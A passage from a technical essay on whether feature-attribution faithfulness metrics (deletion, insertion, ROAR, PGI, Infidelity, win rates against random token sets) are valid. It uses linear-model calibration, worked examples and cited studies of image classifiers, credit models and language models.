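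In this simplified case, feature leakage is the difference between sensitivity and contribution, so it has a linear cause. The two-block images are harder to interpret because integrated gradients and occlusion also highlighted the uninformative block, so the missing distance cannot be the whole explanation. Blanking this block almost never changed the predicted class, which is the evidence that the networks ignored it. But the score for a class can change without changing the prediction, and occlusion measures that score, so the networks may have responded to the block after all.

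### Deletion and insertion on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues found the strong effect of the baseline in tests without retraining. They scored about 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 11 baselines. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the baseline under deletion but was much steadier under insertion.

The linear analysis predicts that deletion is unstable, but it doesn't explain why insertion is stable. On a linear model with one baseline, the two metrics always rank methods the same way, so insertion should have been just as unstable. Its stability must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

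Picard and colleagues attribute insertion's steadier rankings to unrealistic images. They used the network's internal features to measure how far each partly altered image was from its nearest training example. Insertion starts from an image that is all baseline, and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score came from images close to the training data. On this account, a method scores well on insertion mainly by making the image recognisable again in few steps, whichever baseline is used, so steady rankings don't show that insertion is more accurate. On a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, insertion was less steady and deletion was as unreliable as before.

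They also found that no standard baseline is neutral for a network. The baselines that removed the most information produced the least realistic images, and the ResNet-50 confidently assigned a class to several images that contained only the baseline. For each network, they instead generated an image that brings the input to the last layer close to zero. This baseline was a better compromise, but it depends on the model.

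### Which near-random results have a linear cause

Three modifications of the gradient help to separate the causes. Taking absolute values corrects for sign, and multiplying by the input adds the missing distance. Both can change the order of the features on a linear model. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input does not change a linear model's gradient, so if it improves a network's score, the cause is the network's nonlinearity or the shape of the mask.

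When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradient, its ROAR score went from worse than random to slightly better. The below-random score therefore came from ranking pixels by signed value, a cause that also applies to linear models. This does not explain why the squared gradient still scored close to random. On a linear model, the squared gradient and SmoothGrad-Squared rank the pixels identically, but on ImageNet SmoothGrad-Squared did much better, cutting accuracy to 11.1%.

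The ImageNet results of Cai and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Their score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the pixels with the largest attributions and one for removing them. Higher scores are better, and random attributions score zero.

| Explanation | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
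| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On the ResNet-50, multiplying the gradient by the input raises its score from near random to 13.04, as the linear analysis predicts for a test that replaces pixels with a baseline. Averaging also helps, so nonlinearity matters too. On the Swin transformer, multiplying by the input leaves the score close to random, and averaging helps far more. Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons why even integrated gradients fails on the Swin. The output may be nearly flat along most of the path from the baseline, or the effects of different features may cancel. For f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)², the output stays at zero along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features get an attribution of zero, although resetting either one alone to 0 would change the output to 1.

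DiffROAR's negative scores on CIFAR-10 are the hardest to explain. They are based on gradient magnitudes, so the Sign issue cannot explain them, and adversarial training removed them without any correction for distance. Redundant pixels, leaking masks and gradients that change over short distances could all contribute, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

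## Does a near-random score show that the metric is invalid?

A test that gives a linear model's gradient the same score as random numbers seems broken, because the gradient correctly predicts the model's response to any change. Written out, the argument is:

1. The gradient is an exact explanation of a linear model.
2. A valid metric scores exact explanations above random numbers.
3. This metric scores the gradient no better than random numbers.
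4. Therefore this metric is invalid.

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, nearly make this argument. They trained linear models on HELOC credit records and on photographs of skin lesions, then replaced features with their means in order of importance. The gradient scored only slightly better than random numbers. They call this problematic because the gradient is a well-established correct explanation of a linear model. But their conclusion is narrower than step 4, because they reject the test only for explanations of how a model responds to local changes and keep it for explanations that compare an input with a baseline. They also prove that exact contributions get the best possible score on the test.

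The narrower conclusion is right. Step 4 is unsupported, because the second premise is false in this general form.

### Exact explanations that lose to random numbers

The gradient of a linear model gives the output's exact sensitivity to each feature, but not each feature's contribution to the output. Published descriptions often blur this difference. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, write that a linear model's parameters "represent contributions of input features", and they note that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. Yet they also want attributions to add up to the output, which coefficients generally don't. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, are more careful, pointing out that each method computes some mathematical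 property of the model and that calling this property "importance" needs its own justification.

The second premise sounds natural, and researchers use similar requirements to compare metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) builds on diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. If the unfaithful explanations are random numbers, a metric must satisfy the second premise to have high diagnosticity.

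The fix Iselborn and colleagues propose shows what is wrong with this requirement. On a linear model, replacing feature i with its baseline changes the output by wᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ), which averages to zero over inputs when the baseline is the mean. Their new metric, Directed Prediction Change, multiplies each change by the sign of the replacement, rᵢ − xᵢ, and the sign of the attribution. Multiplying by the sign of the replacement gives wᵢ|rᵢ − xᵢ|, which has the same sign as wᵢ at every input, so positive and negative changes no longer cancel. With this correction, the gradient scored much better than the other methods on the linear models.

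But on the corrected test, DeepLiftSHAP, a fast way to estimate Shapley values, often scored below random numbers for the linear HELOC model. In its usual setting it returns contributions, which are exact explanations, as the gradient is. If a valid metric had to score every exact explanation above random, the gradient's result would invalidate the original test, and the contributions' result would invalidate the corrected test too.

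The argument works with the weaker premise that a valid measure of a property scores exact accounts of that property above random numbers, but its conclusion is then narrower. The deletion metric with a mean baseline and one fixed output gives the coefficients the same average score as random numbers, so it is not a valid measure of sensitivity, though it may still measure contribution very well.

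### Choosing what to measure

The property a metric should measure depends on how people use the explanation. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that requiring faithfulness leaves three choices open: what claim about the model people attribute to the explanation, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results into one score. For example, people can read the same attributions as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the top few.

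They rewrote eight published metrics in terms of these choices and sorted them into three groups. The first group, which includes Infidelity, tests whether the attributions predict changes in the output. The second, which includes PGI and the removal test of Samek and colleagues, tests whether altering the top features changes the output. The third, which includes Insertion and PGU, tests whether the top features are enough to support the output, or whether altering the others leaves it unchanged. Metrics within a group can still disagree, as PGI and removal do on a linear model.

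Shanklin and colleagues also prove that metrics from the three groups can contradict one another on a single prediction. Their example has four yes-or-no features and an output of 20. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how three explanations score on infidelity, sufficiency (the loss when only the top two features remain) and comprehensiveness (the loss when those two are removed).

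| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The first gives the exact effect of every single removal but scores worst on the other two tests. This can happen only because the features interact. If their effects added up, features 1 and 2 would be the best pair on both tests, and the first explanation would score best on all three. The conflict between deletion and noise does not depend on interactions, since it occurs even on a linear model.

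Their main case study concerns the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the rejection. One method the official guidance accepts is to name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. On a linear scorecard, the shortfall on factor i is wᵢ(rᵢ − xᵢ), where rᵢ is the average for those applicants. This is the factor's contribution with its sign reversed. A lender who ranked factors by coefficient would give every rejected applicant the same reasons, so a metric for checking these notices should not reward the gradient.

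With a nonlinear model, choosing a baseline does not by itself settle the ranking of reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together raise the log odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the card-use record alone would lower the log odds by 4. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender needs a reason to prefer one ranking over the other, and that the general requirement of faithfulness does not provide one.

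### Four causes of a near-random score

Some low scores result from mistakes, so a tester should find the cause before drawing a conclusion about the metric. The table lists four possible causes, each with the premise it undermines and a check that works on a linear model.

| Cause | Premise | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch: the metric measures contribution | 2 | Score the exact contributions, which should do well |
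| Low resolution: even the best order barely beats random | 3 | Compare the gap between best and random with the sampling error |
| Faulty code | 3 | Calculate the expected scores from w and compare |
| A real defect in the explanation | 1 | Change one feature at a time and compare the effect with its attribution |

Iselborn and colleagues support their diagnosis of mismatch with an experiment on integrated gradients. They turned off multiplication by the input, which on a linear model changes the result from contributions to coefficients. This lowered the score on the original test and generally raised it on the directed one. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar split in an experiment that changed the strength of 116 internal features of a language model. The weights of a linear classifier correlated at 0.41 with the effects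 on a test of direction, but only at 0.10 with those on a test of importance. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlations were −0.05 for direction and 0.26 for importance. These correlations are modest, but a benchmark that used only one of the tests would have favored one kind of explanation.

The metric has low resolution when the coefficients are nearly equal in magnitude. For coefficients of 1.1, 1, −1 and −1.1 and noise of width 1, the best order has a PGI of 5.27, summed over K, and a random order has 5.15. The gradient gets the best score, but a test with 100 noise draws on a single input would probably not detect its lead of about 2%. Averaging over many inputs would. Hard labels make the problem worse because every explanation may score exactly zero.

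A bug can be in the code for the metric, as it probably was for OpenXAI's 2022 scores, or in the code for the explanation. Lee and colleagues found a bug of the second kind with *XAI-Units*. One of their models has features that add the same amount to every class's score, so they don't affect the probabilities and should get no attribution. Gradient times input and integrated gradients had an error of 0.000, but Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. The DeepLIFT paper recommends a normalisation step for attributions computed from the class scores, but Captum applied it to attributions computed from the probabilities. When Lee and colleagues applied it to attributions computed from the class scores, the error fell to zero.

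It isn't always obvious whether a near-random score comes from a bug. Shanklin and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, define an explanation's top features as those with the highest attribution values. For signed coefficients, this means ranking by signed value rather than by magnitude, which probably caused OpenXAI's near-random scores. Benchmarks need to state which ranking they use.

A linear model's coefficients can't be defective, but software may return something else, such as the gradient for the wrong class. On neural networks, explanations can be seriously incomplete. Zhou and colleagues altered bird photographs so that only a known part of each image, such as a watermark, could predict the label. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were over 95% accurate, which was possible only by using the alteration. None of five attribution methods consistently gave nearly all the importance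 to the altered region. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best of the five, gave it 69% of the importance on average, while random numbers would have given it 40%. Some of the importance given to the rest of the image may be correct, because a network could detect a shift in color by comparing the region with its surroundings.

### A calibration test

A tester can separate most of these causes by running the benchmark's own code on a linear model fitted to the same data, with the same baseline and the same choice of output:

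1. Calculate the best order for the metric. For deletion, sort the features by signed contribution. For noise, sort them by the size of the coefficient times the width of the noise.
2. Score the best order, the gradient, the contributions and many random orders. Include both the signed order and the magnitude order.
3. Rescale the results so that the random average is 0 and the best order is 1.

The formula for the last step is

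rescaled score = (random − score) / (random − best)

It works whether higher or lower scores are better. The table applies it to the four-feature example from the earlier sections.

| Order | Deletion | Noise (PGI) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, signed | 1 | 0.20 |
| Contribution, magnitude | 0.90 | −0.29 |
| Gradient, magnitude | 0.21 | 1 |
| Gradient, signed | −0.47 | 0.67 |
| Random, average | 0 | 0 |

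Each metric clearly separates the best order from random, and an exact explanation gets the top score on each. A tester who scored only the gradient under deletion would see 0.21 and might suspect the metric or the code. Scoring the contributions as well shows that the metric works but measures something other than what the gradient describes.

A score from a single input can still be misleading. Of the 24 possible orders, 14 score worse than the gradient's magnitude order under deletion and nine score better, so a score of 0.21 could easily arise by chance. If the features are independent and standard normal, the magnitude order's rescaled score, averaged over many inputs, is 0 when the tester scores one fixed output and 0.51 when the tester scores the predicted class. The calibration therefore also has to match the benchmark's choice of which output to score.

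Testers should report the original scores alongside the rescaled ones, because rescaling could make a small sampling error look like a large difference between explanations. With coefficients of 1.1, 1, −1 and −1.1, for example, it stretches the PGI gap of 0.12 to the full range from 0 to 1. If the best order and random score the same, the formula divides by zero and the metric cannot rank explanations of that model.

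### Testing the numbers as well as the order

The calibration above concerns metrics that use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the size and sign of each attribution, and it is zero for a linear model's gradient whether the features are perturbed with noise or reset to a baseline. The gradient gives the exact change in the model's output for every perturbation, so neither cancellation across inputs nor a small number of samples can worsen its score.

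For any other attribution a, infidelity under independent noise of width 1 is the sum of (aᵢ − wᵢ)² over the features. The four-feature example gives these scores:

| Attribution | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Half the gradient | 3.6 |
| All zeros | 14.3 |
| Standard normal random numbers, average | 18.3 |
| Contributions | 47.3 |

Halving the gradient would not affect any metric that uses only the order of the attributions, but here it counts as an error because the halved attributions predict only half of each change. The contributions score worse than both random numbers and a list of zeros. This is another mismatch, because contributions already include a change in the input.

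Contributions need a different prediction, which is that resetting a set of features to the baseline lowers the output by the sum of those features' contributions. The tester can check this on random sets of features. On a linear model the error is zero for every set. Yeh and colleagues include a closely related test in their framework, and trace the idea to Ancona and colleagues, who correlated the sums with the changes in output.

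Infidelity has practical problems on larger models. Iselborn and colleagues found that, on a network that classifies skin lesions, scores varied so much between noise samples that the methods' ranges overlapped unless the tester used hundreds of samples. The scores also fell in a narrow range, with most LIME settings on the linear image model scoring between about 0.0000654 and 0.0000658. Directed Prediction Change needs 40 model evaluations per image, compared with 640 for Infidelity, and ran eight to ten times faster.

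The two metrics only partly agree. Lower is better for infidelity and higher is better for Directed Prediction Change, so a negative correlation indicates agreement. Excluding LIME, the correlation was −0.71 on the linear HELOC model and −0.42 on a neural network trained on the same data. Among LIME settings on that network it was 0.70, so settings that did well on one metric tended to do badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this result to the narrow spread of infidelity scores and a few outliers, and interpret it as support for their own metric. But the network has no known correct explanation to compare against, so the correlation can't show which metric was wrong.

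The explanation and the test must also use the same output. Iselborn and colleagues say it is common to compute explanations from log odds and evaluate them on probabilities. This mismatch can seriously distort infidelity scores. Near a probability of ½, a small change in the log odds changes the probability by only a quarter as much, so the coefficients predict a change four times too large. An explanation that assigns zero to every feature then has one ninth of the squared error of the exact gradient, unless the tester rescales the attributions first.

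### Tests on hand-built networks

Researchers can know the correct attribution for a nonlinear network if they set its weights themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a 17-layer image classifier this way in *AttributionLab* (2023). It counts the pixels of certain colors and outputs the most common color, so every pixel of these colors matters equally and the background doesn't matter. They used this known answer to rank attribution methods, then tested each metric by comparing its ranking of the methods with that one.

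One version of the network ignores unfamiliar colors. The other responds to them unpredictably, to imitate a trained network that receives images unlike its training data. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the known answer. Sensitivity-N, the third metric, checks whether the total attribution of each random group of N pixels tracks the change in output when that group is removed.

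| Metric | Ignores unfamiliar colors | Responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar colors made every metric worse, and insertion became useless. But the colors are only part of the problem, because insertion and deletion agreed only moderately with the known answer even on the network that ignores unfamiliar colors. Sensitivity-N, the only one of the three metrics that uses the attributions' values, did best on both networks. These correlations are imprecise because they come from few methods.

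The known answer here is a form of contribution, because it concerns the effect of replacing a colored pixel with background, so the choice of baseline matters. Integrated gradients passed the researchers' test when its baseline was the true background, a very dark gray, and failed when it was black. A user would hardly notice the difference, and real photographs have no true background color to use as a baseline.

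### Random controls for language models

Language models have no known answer of this kind, so *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation with random ones. The test keeps the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest attributions, deletes the rest and measures how much of the model's original score remains. It then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance level. Because the same number of tokens is deleted each time, the comparison corrects for damage that would occur whichever tokens were deleted.

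The experiments covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks, using gradients and attention weights as explanations. The win rate against random sets was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explanation, and 14 of those 18 used the gradient. For one film review containing the words "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient picked out the word "a" and scored worse than every random set.

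Basu and Chakraborty call explanations with win rates below 50% anti-faithful and warn that they mislead users. The evidence for most of the 18 explanations in this group is weaker than this suggests. Nine had win rates between 45% and 50%, and the paper's confidence intervals for other low scores extend about five points either way. Only two were below 40%, the threshold for anti-faithful results in the paper's chart.

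The method of removing tokens also matters. Besides deleting the unselected tokens, Basu and Chakraborty tried replacing them with text from other examples. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under replacement, while the gradient's hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. The same attention explanations for the same model therefore look better than the gradient under deletion and worse than chance under replacement.

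Random controls show the chance level but not how well the best possible explanation would score, which is a problem for short texts. In a separate test on short film reviews with BERT, an older language model, LIME beat random sets significantly on only 11.4% of reviews, and three other methods did so on none. If a review has ten words and the tester keeps two, there are only 45 possible pairs, so 100 random draws will include the explanation's own pair about twice. These repeats count against the explanation in the significance test, so even the best pair would typically get a p-value of about 0.03, before any correction for testing hundreds of reviews. Also scoring the best pair would show how much of the low success rate comes from the length of the text.

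A win rate below chance alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the gradient has a real defect, which is plausible for a large nonlinear model, or is mismatched with the metric. The gradient measures sensitivity, while keeping a few tokens and removing the rest tests something closer to contribution.

### What a linear model cannot test

A metric that passes the calibration test can identify the right explanation when the model has no interactions and behaves the same way everywhere. Neural networks have neither property. PGI gives the gradient the best possible score on a linear model, but it failed on some of the models that Rawal and colleagues designed to behave differently on unrealistic inputs.

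A removal test can also give a correct explanation a misleading score when features interact. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so whichever feature is removed first appears useless. This can't happen with a linear model, because removing a given feature always has the same effect, whichever features have already been removed.

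Attribution methods have the same limitation. In *XAI-Units*, gradient times input had no error on the weighted sum, but its average squared error was 11.9 on a network in which a value of zero carries information and 3.3 on one that computes a logical "or". KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, was also exact on the weighted sum but had an error of 0.47 on a network in which some features cancel others. Zhang and colleagues note that in their own test, a failure on one suitable model disproves the claim that a method works on all such models, but a pass doesn't prove it.

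Testers can extend the calibration by adding one known complication at a time. A simple next step could use the previous section's two-feature model with one ReLU unit. In that model, one feature order scores best under deletion and the opposite order scores best under very narrow noise, and each result is correct for the property being measured.
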